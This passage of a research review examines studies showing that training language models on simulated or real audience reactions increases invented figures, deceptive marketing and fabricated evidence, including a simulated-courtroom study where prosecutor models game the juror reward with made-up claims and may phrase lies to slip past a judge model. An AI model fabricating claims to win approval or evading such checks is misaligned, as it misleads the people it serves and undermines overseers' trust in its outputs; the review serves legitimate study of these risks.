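GPT-4o then answered fixed questions, which El and Zou call probes, about 1,024 new texts of each kind. In the disinformation probe for campaign messages and posts, it checked whether the text contained any number or quantitative claim that was not in its source. Non-numerical inventions, such as a made-up celebrity, would not count. Pitches had a separate probe for misrepresentation.

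The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version in the simulated votes and how many of its texts GPT-4o flagged. "Winners" means rejection fine-tuning and "comments" means text feedback.

| Generator and task | Win rate, winners | Win rate, comments | Flagged before training | Flagged, winners | Flagged, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pitches | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
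| Qwen, campaign messages | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Qwen, posts | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, pitches | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Llama, campaign messages | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Llama, posts | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Every trained model won at least slightly more than half the votes, and GPT-4o flagged more texts from the trained model in five of the six rows. El and Zou also checked campaign messages for populist language and posts for encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Both rose for both models, though unsafe encouragement rose by only a few posts.

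### Checking the headline figures

The strongest result is the rise in the share of Qwen's posts flagged for disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is the 188.6% increase given in the abstract. About 49 posts in 1,024 were flagged instead of 17, a difference too large to attribute to chance in the choice of articles.

With text feedback, by contrast, the flagged share of Llama's posts fell by 28.9%, from about 80 posts to 57, although the simulated readers preferred the trained model's posts. If the audience simply liked invented numbers, Llama should have learned to supply more of them too. El and Zou don't report whether drafts with an unsupported number won more votes than drafts without one, which would have tested this directly.

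The sales figures are much weaker. According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from differently trained versions of Llama. The 6.3% is how far Llama's win rate exceeded 50% after training on winners alone. The 14.0% is the relative increase in misrepresentation for the Llama trained with comments, whose rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024.

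Even those three pitches are doubtful evidence of an increase. GPT-4o ran the probe three times on each set of texts. In two runs, it flagged 2.54% of the pitches from each model, trained and untrained. The whole increase comes from the other run, in which it happened to flag 1.76% of the untrained model's pitches.

The election figures combine results from different models as well as different methods. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. This doesn't consistently exaggerate the harm, since Llama with text feedback had a larger increase in disinformation (26.2%) and a smaller one in populism (8.5%). Only the social media figures come from a single model and method. El and Zou's abstract in the programme of ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, combines the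 figures in the same way.

The abstract also mixes two kinds of percentage. "7.5%" more engagement means 7.5 percentage points above an even split of the votes, whereas "188.6%" more disinformation is growth from a small base, equal to 3.1 percentage points. A summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, is easier to interpret because it gives win rates and fault rates for the same model, Qwen.

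The standard deviations El and Zou report measure how much GPT-4o's verdicts varied when it evaluated the same texts repeatedly, not how much the results would vary with new texts or a second training run.

The study also lacks a control for the effect of fine-tuning itself. Choosing between two drafts can at most double the rate of a rare fault among the training examples, in this case from 1.66% to about 3.3%. Qwen reached 3.97% when trained on winning drafts alone and 4.79% when comments were included. Chance could explain some of the gap, but fine-tuning may also have changed how often Qwen quotes figures, regardless of which drafts it learned from. A model trained on randomly chosen drafts would have shown how much of the rise was due to the audience.

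In a check of the probes, people and GPT-4o agreed on 18 of 20 texts for each probe in the table, but 20 texts are too few to establish an error rate for faults this rare. If GPT-4o missed an invented number in 2% of the posts it passed, that would be about 20 posts, more than it flagged in the untrained Qwen's output.

The misrepresentation probe is also oddly worded. It tests whether a pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct, wording based on American consumer law. Read literally, it tests whether the pitch endorses deception, not whether its claims match the product description, so it may miss many ordinary invented claims.

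### The watch case and the death toll

One product in the sales test was a protective case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included "high-quality materials", which is too vague to be clearly false. The model trained with comments wrote "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description doesn't mention silicone.

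Many watch cases are made of silicone, so the claim might well be true for this product. It is still unfaithful in the sense used here, and a customer who wanted silicone would be relying on a guess.

In the social media example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The untrained model's post gave no figures, and the post from the model trained on winners alone correctly gave "at least 78 people dead and 180 injured". The post from the model trained with text feedback put the death toll at 80.

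The incentive probably lies in giving a death toll at all, since readers have little apparent reason to like a post that reports 80 deaths more than one that reports 78. A model that has learned through training to include numbers will sometimes misquote or round them, an error the untrained model avoids when it leaves the toll out. El and Zou's probe counts posts with an unsupported number rather than the share of numbers that are wrong, so the count would rise as more posts included figures, even if the model copied them as accurately as before.

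The error is small, but it can mislead readers. The post replaces "at least 78", which allows for a higher toll, with "80", a number nobody in the article gave. A program that compared the post's figures with the article's would easily catch the error, but a reader scrolling past would not.

### When the audience changes

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside, all drawn at random. The trained models again won more than half the votes in every task, often by a wider margin than before.

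The factual results were mixed. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 77.4% with text feedback but fell by 11.9% with rejection fine-tuning. In Llama's posts, it fell with both methods. In campaign messages, the average change was zero. Misrepresentation and populism rose in all eight comparisons, with populism rising by 14% to 25%. Across all the probes, there were increases in 18 of 20 comparisons with the film characters and in 13 of 20 with the demographic audience.

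El and Zou respond that the phenomenon replicates, but that its strength depends on the audience and the probe. They consider the findings on populism and misrepresentation robust, and those on disinformation more sensitive to how the audience is specified. They suggest that the rhetoric behind disinformation may appeal to a character's worldview and experience, which are included in a biography but not in a demographic profile. This is possible, but the numbers also have a more ordinary explanation.

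Neither audience had influenced the untrained models, so their fault rates should differ between the two experiments only by chance. But GPT-4o flagged 7.78% of the untrained Llama's posts in one experiment and 5.86% in the other. That gap is about 20 posts, nearly as large as the 23-post fall that training seemed to produce. Qwen's starting rate also differed, at 1.66% and 2.70%, but its rate after training with text feedback was 4.79% both times, about 120% above the average starting rate. So the rise in Qwen's disinformation with text feedback looks real, but its size is uncertain, and most of the smaller changes could be rises or falls if the experiments were repeated.

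### Do people like what simulated audiences like?

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. They recruited 40 participants and kept the 38 who passed the attention checks. The participants saw pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one from the model before training and one from after, and chose which made them more likely to buy. The trained model won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is very close to the 55.9% that Llama with text feedback won in simulation, which identifies it as the model tested.

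The analysis treats the 925 choices as independent, but 19 people judged each pair, and most of them would choose the same description if it were obviously better. If opinions about the same pair have a mild correlation of 0.1, the margin of error grows from about 3.2 percentage points to 5.3. The trained model would still beat chance, but by only slightly more than the margin of error.

The test is good evidence that training on simulated customers made the pitches more appealing to people. It doesn't show that people reward false claims, because participants didn't see the product information and the model had added at most about three misrepresentations per thousand pitches. The strong evidence of invented figures comes from Qwen's posts, which nobody tested on human readers. Nobody tested the campaign messages on people either, though other researchers have measured political persuasion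 in real people.

El and Zou suggest that training on real users might reduce the problem, because people have outside knowledge and may penalise fabrication. How much this helps will depend on what the company records. Someone who has followed the news from Quetta might object to a wrong death toll. But someone who buys a watch case advertised as silicone finds out that it isn't only when it arrives, so a return or complaint would reflect the error, but the purchase would not.

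Other research gives reasons to doubt that models give higher ratings to the content people engage with. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora and the forum site Reddit. They compared each answer only with others to the same question, since a popular question brings votes to all its answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, Claude's ranking of the answers had an average correlation of 0.18 with the ranking by votes. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 0 and −0.13. All four models picked the most popular of four answers less than 17% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, although ties in their scores may explain part of the gap.

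The researchers also asked models to write answers aimed at each of four levels of popularity. They trained predictors to recognise the level from an answer's logic, emotion and expression. A predictor trained on AI answers ranked other AI answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.947, but its correlation on real answers was −0.073. The models wrote consistently different answers for each level, but those differences did not carry over to real answers. A predictor trained on real answers did much better on AI answers, with a correlation of 0.759.

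To make an answer more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among real users, popularity was associated with emotion and memorable wording, and weakly negatively associated with explicit reasoning. Statistics are a common form of evidence, and simulated audiences may reward them more than people do. If so, training on those audiences would encourage a generator to invent figures even where real users would hardly have rewarded them.

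Votes are an imperfect standard too, because they depend on when an answer appeared, who wrote it and what the site promoted. When Zhang and colleagues showed 100 people AI answers beside matched real ones, they preferred the AI answers 60.4% of the time, even though they found the real answers more human-like in 93.3% of comparisons. So people's choices in a survey don't necessarily match their behaviour on a website. El and Zou's purchase test was a survey of the same kind, so a description that people chose in it might not sell more watch cases.

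Personas may make a simulated audience less realistic. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used Upworthy's headline tests to compare ten demographic personas with a prompt asking for a generic reader's reaction. Each approach scored every headline 30 times. With GPT-4.1, the personas picked the winning headline 42.0% of the time and the generic reader 61.7%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 39.1% and 54.8%. The study is exploratory and covers a single panel, on 188 tests chosen because they had a clear winner. It suggests that adding biographical detail to a prompt doesn't guarantee realism.

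*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) cites a slightly better result from SimAB, a system whose synthetic personas agreed with 67% of 47 real A/B tests. With so few tests, the true rate could be from about 54% to 80%.

A generator can also learn the quirks of a particular simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents to complete tasks for a user played by a language model. When the simulated user ran at a low temperature, which makes its replies more predictable, the agents' reward stayed high during training but their performance on an outside test got worse. A more varied simulator prevented the decline. El and Zou's 20 characters had different biographies, but GPT-4o mini played all of them, so they may have had the same tastes.

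Meta had a related problem with a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that one version reached a win rate of 70.7% according to the reward model while real engagement fell. Meta's engineers then decided to keep the win rates of later versions below 65%. That limit would not have flagged any of El and Zou's trained models as overtrained, since their highest win rate with either audience was 58.8%.

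### Invented evidence in a simulated courtroom

The closest later test of El and Zou's claim, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), uses longer training and a better way to count fabrications. It draws on 1,221 historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another language model plays a juror and gives a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward is essentially the rise in that probability. Any evidence not grounded in the list counts as fabricated.

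The researchers trained each prosecutor with GRPO for 100 steps. Against a stubborn juror who started at a probability of 10%, the untrained models fabricated about one claim per case, and the trained models fabricated more than six. Training also made the models much more persuasive, increasing the average rise in the juror's probability from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Models trained against a neutral juror, who started at 50%, gave false information in 73% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for those trained against the stubborn juror.

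This effect is much larger than the one El and Zou found, as one would expect from 100 updates that keep rewarding whatever currently works. The prosecutors also invented more claims in tasks outside their training, when playing a nutritionist or someone persuading a buyer to view a house.

Wei and colleagues also checked which tactics were associated with success, a comparison missing from *Moloch's Bargain*. Across 8,800 simulated trials, after adjusting for differences between cases and prompts, false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with convincing the juror. Ordinary logical argument was also associated with success, so a prosecutor could have earned a high reward honestly, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. These are correlations, but together with the rise during training they make a good case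 that the simulated juror's decisions rewarded invented evidence.

Some of the fabrications may not have been deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether their fabricated claims were true according to the evidence, models from later in training accepted more of the same claims than earlier ones. They made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately.

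The simulated juror, which accepted six made-up claims, is a poor stand-in for a person. It heard no defence barrister and had no witnesses to question. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also found strategic deception among bargaining agents, but only in simulation.

### Making fabrication cost something

El and Zou's instructions to stay truthful didn't prevent the rise in Qwen's invented figures, and Wei and colleagues had little more success with more detailed instructions. They gave the prosecutor definitions of 31 acceptable tactics and 11 unacceptable ones. Before reinforcement learning, the definitions reduced the use of unacceptable tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger. Adding a round of fine-tuning on clean examples reduced it further, by up to 45%. Most of the benefit disappeared during training on the juror's reactions. The models still used prohibited tactics, although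 their written reasoning showed that they could identify which ones the prompt prohibited.

Teaching the models to recognise fabrication didn't help either. An extra training task brought their accuracy at identifying made-up claims close to 100%, but they used about as many unacceptable tactics as before. Being able to identify a false claim doesn't make a model less likely to use it if the reward is the same.

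Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each unacceptable tactic that a judge model detected, a heavy penalty given that the juror's probability could rise by at most 0.9. After 200 steps, these tactics had fallen by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger. Starting from clean examples written by GPT-5.4 mini increased the reductions to 72% and 61%. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change their mind, while distortion of the facts was harder to remove.

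The penalty also made the prosecutors less persuasive. Without the clean examples, persuasiveness rose by only 27% in the smaller model and 26% in the larger, compared with about 76% and 132% when nothing discouraged fabrication. With the examples, it rose by 31% and 49%. Some of the apparent improvement in honesty may be an artefact, because the same language model played the juror, detected the tactics for the penalty and counted them in the final evaluation. A prosecutor that learned to phrase its fabrications so that this model missed them would appear more honest than it was.

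A company selling products for thousands of merchants often can't tell which of their claims are false. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated such a marketplace in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. The merchants were language models that saw some of a product's true attributes and their rivals' listings. Even when told to be honest, and without any training on sales, they made up attributes in 63% to 80% of listings under competitive pressure. Correct guesses about attributes the merchant hadn't seen didn't count as made up. The rate in El and Zou's pitches was 1% to 3%, and the difference shows how much a fault rate depends on the task and on what the researchers count.

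Yang and colleagues' remedy is a penalty on the merchant's reputation that relies only on customers' complaints:

penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × max(0, complaint rate − τ)

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The penalty applies only when a seller's complaint rate exceeds the threshold τ, about 7.5% in the experiments, because honest sellers get some complaints by mistake. The factor with λ, about 3.6, makes penalties heavier for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less closely and so complain less often about each lie. At a complaint rate of 10%, a seller with a reputation of 0.8 loses more than twice as much as one with 0.2.

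The merchants fabricated much less when this penalty reduced their sales, provided they also received a short note after each fall in reputation prompting them to reconsider what they had done. Merchants whose reputation the researchers held high never received the note and continued to fabricate. In principle, developers could include the same penalty in a training reward, alongside purchases or clicks.

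This mechanism works only if buyers notice that they were misled. In the simulation, the researchers set the chance that a misled customer would complain. On a real site, a buyer might not learn that a "fully waterproof" speaker isn't waterproof until it gets wet, and might never learn that a "clinically tested" product wasn't tested.

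## Accuracy when a chatbot is optimised for political persuasion

The experiments with simulated voters and jurors can't show whether real people reward the same things. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had chatbots argue about politics with tens of thousands of British adults. They trained a reward model on the changes in people's opinions, used it to choose some of the chatbots' replies, and counted the false claims. The more persuasive chatbots usually made more claims and got a larger share of them wrong. It is less clear whether the false claims helped persuade people.

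### Measuring persuasion and accuracy

The study consisted of three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers report 76,977 participants, but this counts some of the 42,357 people who took part more than once. Each participant discussed one of 707 political positions, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. One of 19 language models tried to persuade them of the position in a text conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

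Participants answered three questions before and after the conversation, on scales from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second score and averaged the three. The persuasive effect is the difference in final attitudes between these participants and a control group, most of whom had chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as cats or smartphones. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, so participants were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

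The chatbots had no source document to follow, so the study measured factuality rather than faithfulness. GPT-4o extracted all 466,769 checkable claims from the chatbots' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. By that standard, 81% were accurate.

To validate this process, two professional fact-checkers counted and rated the claims in 198 messages. The average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's counts at 0.87, and the average of their accuracy ratings correlated with its ratings at 0.84. The agreement is good, but all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the more accurate models in the study. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly across the range of accuracy, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample.

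A high correlation also doesn't rule out a checker that is consistently too harsh. The 0 to 100 scale had no separate category for claims that the checker couldn't verify, so some claims rated inaccurate may have been true but obscure. This could exaggerate the error rate of a chatbot that cites little-known studies.

### Selecting the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues built the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They trained it to predict how persuasive a whole conversation would be from the conversation up to a given point. To reduce overfitting, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message and the participant's ratings of the conversation, but none of the training targets concerned accuracy.

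At each turn, the researchers used the reward model for best-of-n selection, choosing from 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third. This left the chatbot's weights unchanged. By Beirami and colleagues' formula, the KL divergence of each reply from the chatbot's usual output was at most about 1.6 with 12 candidates and 2.0 with 20. Because the system made a new selection at every turn, the divergence over a whole conversation could be higher.

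The researchers also used SFT to train Meta's open Llama models to imitate 9,270 conversations that had changed participants' attitudes more than expected, given their starting views and backgrounds. They could not do this with most of the commercial models, whose weights are private, so they tested only selection on those.

The table shows each method's average effect compared with the same models without it. Persuasion is measured in points on the attitude scale, and accuracy as the change in the percentage of claims rated accurate.

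| Method and models | Persuasion | Claims per conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection from 12, open models | +2.32 | +1.15 | −2.22 |
| Imitation, open models | +0.26 | +0.42 | +4.89 |
| Selection from 12, commercial models | −0.08 | +0.11 | −1.20 |
| Selection from 20, commercial models | +0.80 | +0.32 | −0.30 |

On the open models, selection clearly increased persuasion and the number of claims, and clearly reduced accuracy. Unlike most of the advertising papers, this study compares accuracy with and without a reward based on real people's reactions. The fall in accuracy is small, but it understates the rise in false claims. For example, if a conversation would have contained five claims, 75% of them accurate, selection would raise the expected number of false claims from 1.25 to about 1.7. Roughly two-thirds of that increase would come from making more claims.

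Selection had less effect on the commercial models. With 20 candidates, it made them slightly more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy. This result is an exception to the abstract's claim that methods which increased persuasiveness "systematically decreased factual accuracy". Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidate replies may have been too similar for selection by the reward model to make much difference. Reinforcement learning could have a larger effect on both persuasion and accuracy because it can change the replies a model writes, rather than only select among them.

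The Llama models probably became more accurate through imitation partly because they were copying GPT-4o. The researchers chose the examples only for their persuasiveness, but they left out conversations with the weaker models, and many of the rest came from GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74% for the largest Llama model. A model that imitated only its own most persuasive conversations might not have improved.

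### More claims and more errors

The researchers also randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight persuasion strategies. These included telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, and asking questions before arguing. An "information" prompt told the chatbot to lead with evidence, cite specific studies and focus on facts the participant was unlikely to know. It changed attitudes the most, by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that simply told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible.

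The next table gives the results from the third experiment. The number of inaccurate claims is estimated by multiplying the average number of claims by the percentage rated inaccurate.

| Model | Prompt | Claims | Accurate | Inaccurate claims | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | other | 2.9 | 90% | 0.3 | 8.5 |
| | information | 10.9 | 84% | 1.7 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | other | 8.3 | 82% | 1.5 | 10.5 |
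| | information | 22.3 | 72% | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | other | 9.4 | 78% | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| | information | 27.8 | 62% | 10.5 | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | other | 13.0 | 73% | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| | information | 35.3 | 45% | 19.4 | 11.8 |

For every model, the information prompt increased persuasion and the number of claims but reduced accuracy. A likely reason is that a chatbot uses the best-known evidence first. To make 25 claims in a few minutes, and to make them new to the participant, it has to use details it reproduces less reliably.

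The two versions of GPT-4o suggest that a company's own training can have a similar effect. Across all prompts, the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show what caused either change, and it may not have been aiming for persuasion.

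Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that persuasiveness depends largely on information density, defined as the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight prompts, they estimate that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. One exception was a prompt in the third experiment to stress how many other people agreed. It produced 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the basic instruction, but was no more persuasive.

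Density also explains only part of what the reward model selected for. At 0.30 points per claim, the 1.15 extra claims from the open models would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that selection added. The per-claim estimate comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to selection. Even so, the reward model probably also favoured replies that were clearer, more relevant or better argued, none of which requires inventing anything.

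To estimate what someone could achieve by combining every method, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations whose settings should have been the most persuasive. These conversations changed attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30.0% of them inaccurate, whereas the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That works out at about 6.8 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9. (An earlier preprint of the study gives 22.1 claims and 29.7%, or about 6.6 false claims.)

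False claims were therefore about seven and a half times as common in the most persuasive conversations, while persuasion was only 69% higher. Most of the increase in false claims comes from the fourfold rise in the number of claims, and the rest from the near doubling of the error rate. These figures combine the effects of the model, the prompt and the reward model, so they don't show what training on persuasion would do by itself.

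### Are false claims a cause or a by-product?

Two things could explain why the most persuasive chatbots made more false claims. People may find invented evidence especially convincing, perhaps because a model can invent exactly the statistic an argument needs. A reward for persuasion would then directly favour made-up evidence. Alternatively, people may respond to a large amount of apparent evidence, and the chatbot may make more mistakes as it supplies more. The reward would then favour dense arguments without penalising the errors in them.

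Hackenburg and colleagues tested the first explanation by telling the largest Llama model it could fabricate evidence whenever a lie would be more persuasive. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this changed persuasion by −0.73 points (95% interval −1.74 to 0.28). Permission to lie gave the chatbot no detectable advantage, and any advantage was probably very small.

The weakness of this test is that the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, which at ten claims per conversation would mean one extra false claim in every four conversations. The model may not have fully complied with the instruction, or it may not have been able to distinguish its false claims from its true ones. The result could have been different if the chatbot had invented half its evidence.

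To test whether false claims were especially persuasive, the researchers also compared average persuasion across all combinations of model, prompt and training, taking account of both the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. In all four sets of conversations, combinations with more inaccurate claims were estimated to be less persuasive than others with the same total, and the difference was statistically significant in two sets.

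In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only 0.01 points more. The estimate for inaccurate claims was even lower in the first set of conversations, but that set included very small models, which made more mistakes and argued badly. Their weak arguments could explain this even if participants never noticed an inaccurate claim.

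Grok-3 illustrates why falsehood looks like a by-product. With the information prompt, Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 each made about 16 accurate claims per conversation, but Grok-3 added about 13 more inaccurate ones. If the extra false claims had helped much, Grok-3 should have been more persuasive, but it was 3.7 points less persuasive. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and GPT-4.5 may have argued better.

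Together, these results support the idea that people reward dense information and that false claims come with it. They aren't conclusive, because the researchers randomly assigned prompts and models but never varied the number of claims or their accuracy separately. A prompt that asks for evidence also changes an argument's tone and structure. Averages over whole conversations can't show whether one invented figure at the right moment changed somebody's mind.

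Inaccuracy can also be hard to remove when it is a by-product of optimising for persuasion. Suppose a chatbot has ten true facts that support a policy, but participants are most persuaded when it makes 25 claims. It can only reach 25 by adding false ones. Forcing it to be accurate would then make it less persuasive, even if participants find each false claim no more persuasive than a true one.

### What listeners notice

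In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, some of the same researchers tested the role of information more directly (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They compared newer chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters. In one experiment, they limited the chatbot to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. The chatbot's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving it level with debaters who had practised against it.

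This fits the density explanation. The limit also made the messages shorter and slower, but participants' ratings suggest that information mattered most. Their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With only 13 groups, the difference between the two figures is weak evidence by itself. But participants also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was wrong. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the persuader had "lied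 or made things up" was only 0.05.

The two studies differ on whether false claims persuade as well as true ones, but neither found that false claims persuade better. Even equal persuasiveness would be a problem for training, because a reward for persuasion would not favour true claims, and a model can always make up another statistic but may run out of real ones.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' data can't show why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little persuasive effect, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without examining any of them closely. If so, plausible made-up claims would work as well as real ones.

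Dense arguments can still be accurate. Accuracy varied widely between the chatbots in this study, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

### Persuasion with accuracy enforced

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful test of whether a chatbot can still persuade when it is told to be accurate. American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for it or against it. In one experiment, the instructions allowed the chatbot to lie. In the next, they told it to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares the two experiments. A claim counts as false if a fact-checking model with web access rated it below 40 out of 100.

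| GPT-4o's task | Instructions | False claims | Change in belief, in the intended direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue against the theory | lying allowed | 4.5% | 12.9 points |
| | accurate claims only | 4.0% | 11.0 points |
| Argue for the theory | lying allowed | 22.8% | 11.9 points |
| | accurate claims only | 5.9% | 4.6 points |

Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its persuasive effect by about two-thirds when it argued for the theories. The requirement made no reliable difference when it argued against them, a task in which it had seldom used false claims.

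Density alone does not easily explain the size of this fall. Across both tasks, the average number of substantive claims per conversation hardly changed between the two experiments, at 12.6 and 12.0. When the chatbot had to defend a position that was nearly always false, much of its persuasive power seems to have depended on false evidence. The British policy debates were different, because there is usually some real evidence on both sides of a question such as high-speed rail.

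Costello and colleagues recruited separate groups for the two experiments instead of randomly assigning participants to one set of instructions or the other, which weakens this comparison. The demand for accuracy may also have made GPT-4o argue for the theories more cautiously. That could have reduced its effect even if removing the false claims made little difference.

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them, and said they had learned more from the supporting arguments. Claims in these supporting arguments were about five times as likely to be false. A reward model trained on the participants' ratings would have favoured the less accurate chatbot. However, participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, and may have given higher ratings because they enjoyed having their suspicions confirmed.

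An instruction to be truthful therefore worked well for GPT-4o, which nobody had tuned on the participants' reactions. It may not work as well after such training, because similar instructions lost most of their benefit during reinforcement learning in the simulated courtroom. Costello and colleagues did not train their chatbot on changes in belief, and the two studies of political persuasion did not penalise false claims. None of the three tested how much less persuasive a chatbot would be if its training rewarded accuracy as well as changes in real people's opinions.

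## Chat assistants trained on human ratings and user feedback

Companies train chat assistants on preferences to make them more useful in general, not to win clicks or arguments. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though a language model often supplies some of the feedback. If this training made assistants less truthful, the problem would extend far beyond advertisements and notifications. Several experiments found that this training made models less accurate, but the best known has serious flaws, and in other experiments the same kind of training made models more accurate.

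### Long answers and unfamiliar facts

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy after each stage of training in *FLAME*. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people, then applied DPO. The preference pairs came from the fine-tuned model rating how well its own answers followed the instructions, so these preferences may differ from people's.

The researchers scored the answers with FActScore, which splits a text into short factual claims and gives the share that a reference source supports. The table shows this share and the average number of correct and false claims per answer.

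| Test | Stage | Share correct | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of 183 people | pretrained | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| | SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| | SFT and DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| 241 general factual requests | SFT | 38.6% | 16.7 | 29.0 |
| | SFT and DPO | 41.6% | 22.9 | 34.6 |
| 141 knowledge-heavy requests | SFT | 54.4% | 21.2 | 25.8 |
| | SFT and DPO | 52.9% | 28.1 | 26.8 |

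DPO raised the number of false claims per biography by 31% and the number of correct ones by 17%. The share of correct claims fell by 2.4 percentage points, a small change for a test of this size. On the general requests, that share rose by 3 points, but the number of false claims per answer still increased because the answers became 64% longer.

Whether DPO made this model less truthful therefore depends on the measure. After DPO, the average answer contained more errors on all three tests, but an individual claim was slightly more likely to be correct on one test and slightly less likely on the other two.

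Lin and colleagues blame factual errors on a reward that favours long, detailed answers. When they asked a model trained with DPO for a biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, it wrote at length and got many facts wrong. Its detailed biography of the better-known actor Ji Sung was mostly correct.

The larger fall in accuracy came earlier, during SFT. The comparison with the pretrained model is inexact because that model had five examples in its prompt, which may have affected the length of its answers. But in Naboulsi's study, most of the increase in fabricated citations had also happened by the end of SFT.

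To find out why, Lin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Giving the pretrained model access to retrieved documents raised the accuracy of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then fine-tuned the model on these more accurate biographies and tested it without the documents. It scored 35.7%, slightly below the 37.9% it reached after fine-tuning on biographies it had written without them.

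DPO had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell to 23.5% when the preferred biography in each pair came from the model with documents and the rejected one came from the model without them. This happened even though the preferred biographies were more accurate on average.

The likely reason is that the better biographies contained facts the model had never learned. If one of them gives an obscure politician's birthplace, the model may not retain that fact, but it can learn that a good biography includes a birthplace and then invent one for the next politician. Training on preference pairs can therefore lead a model to make things up even when the preferred text is true.

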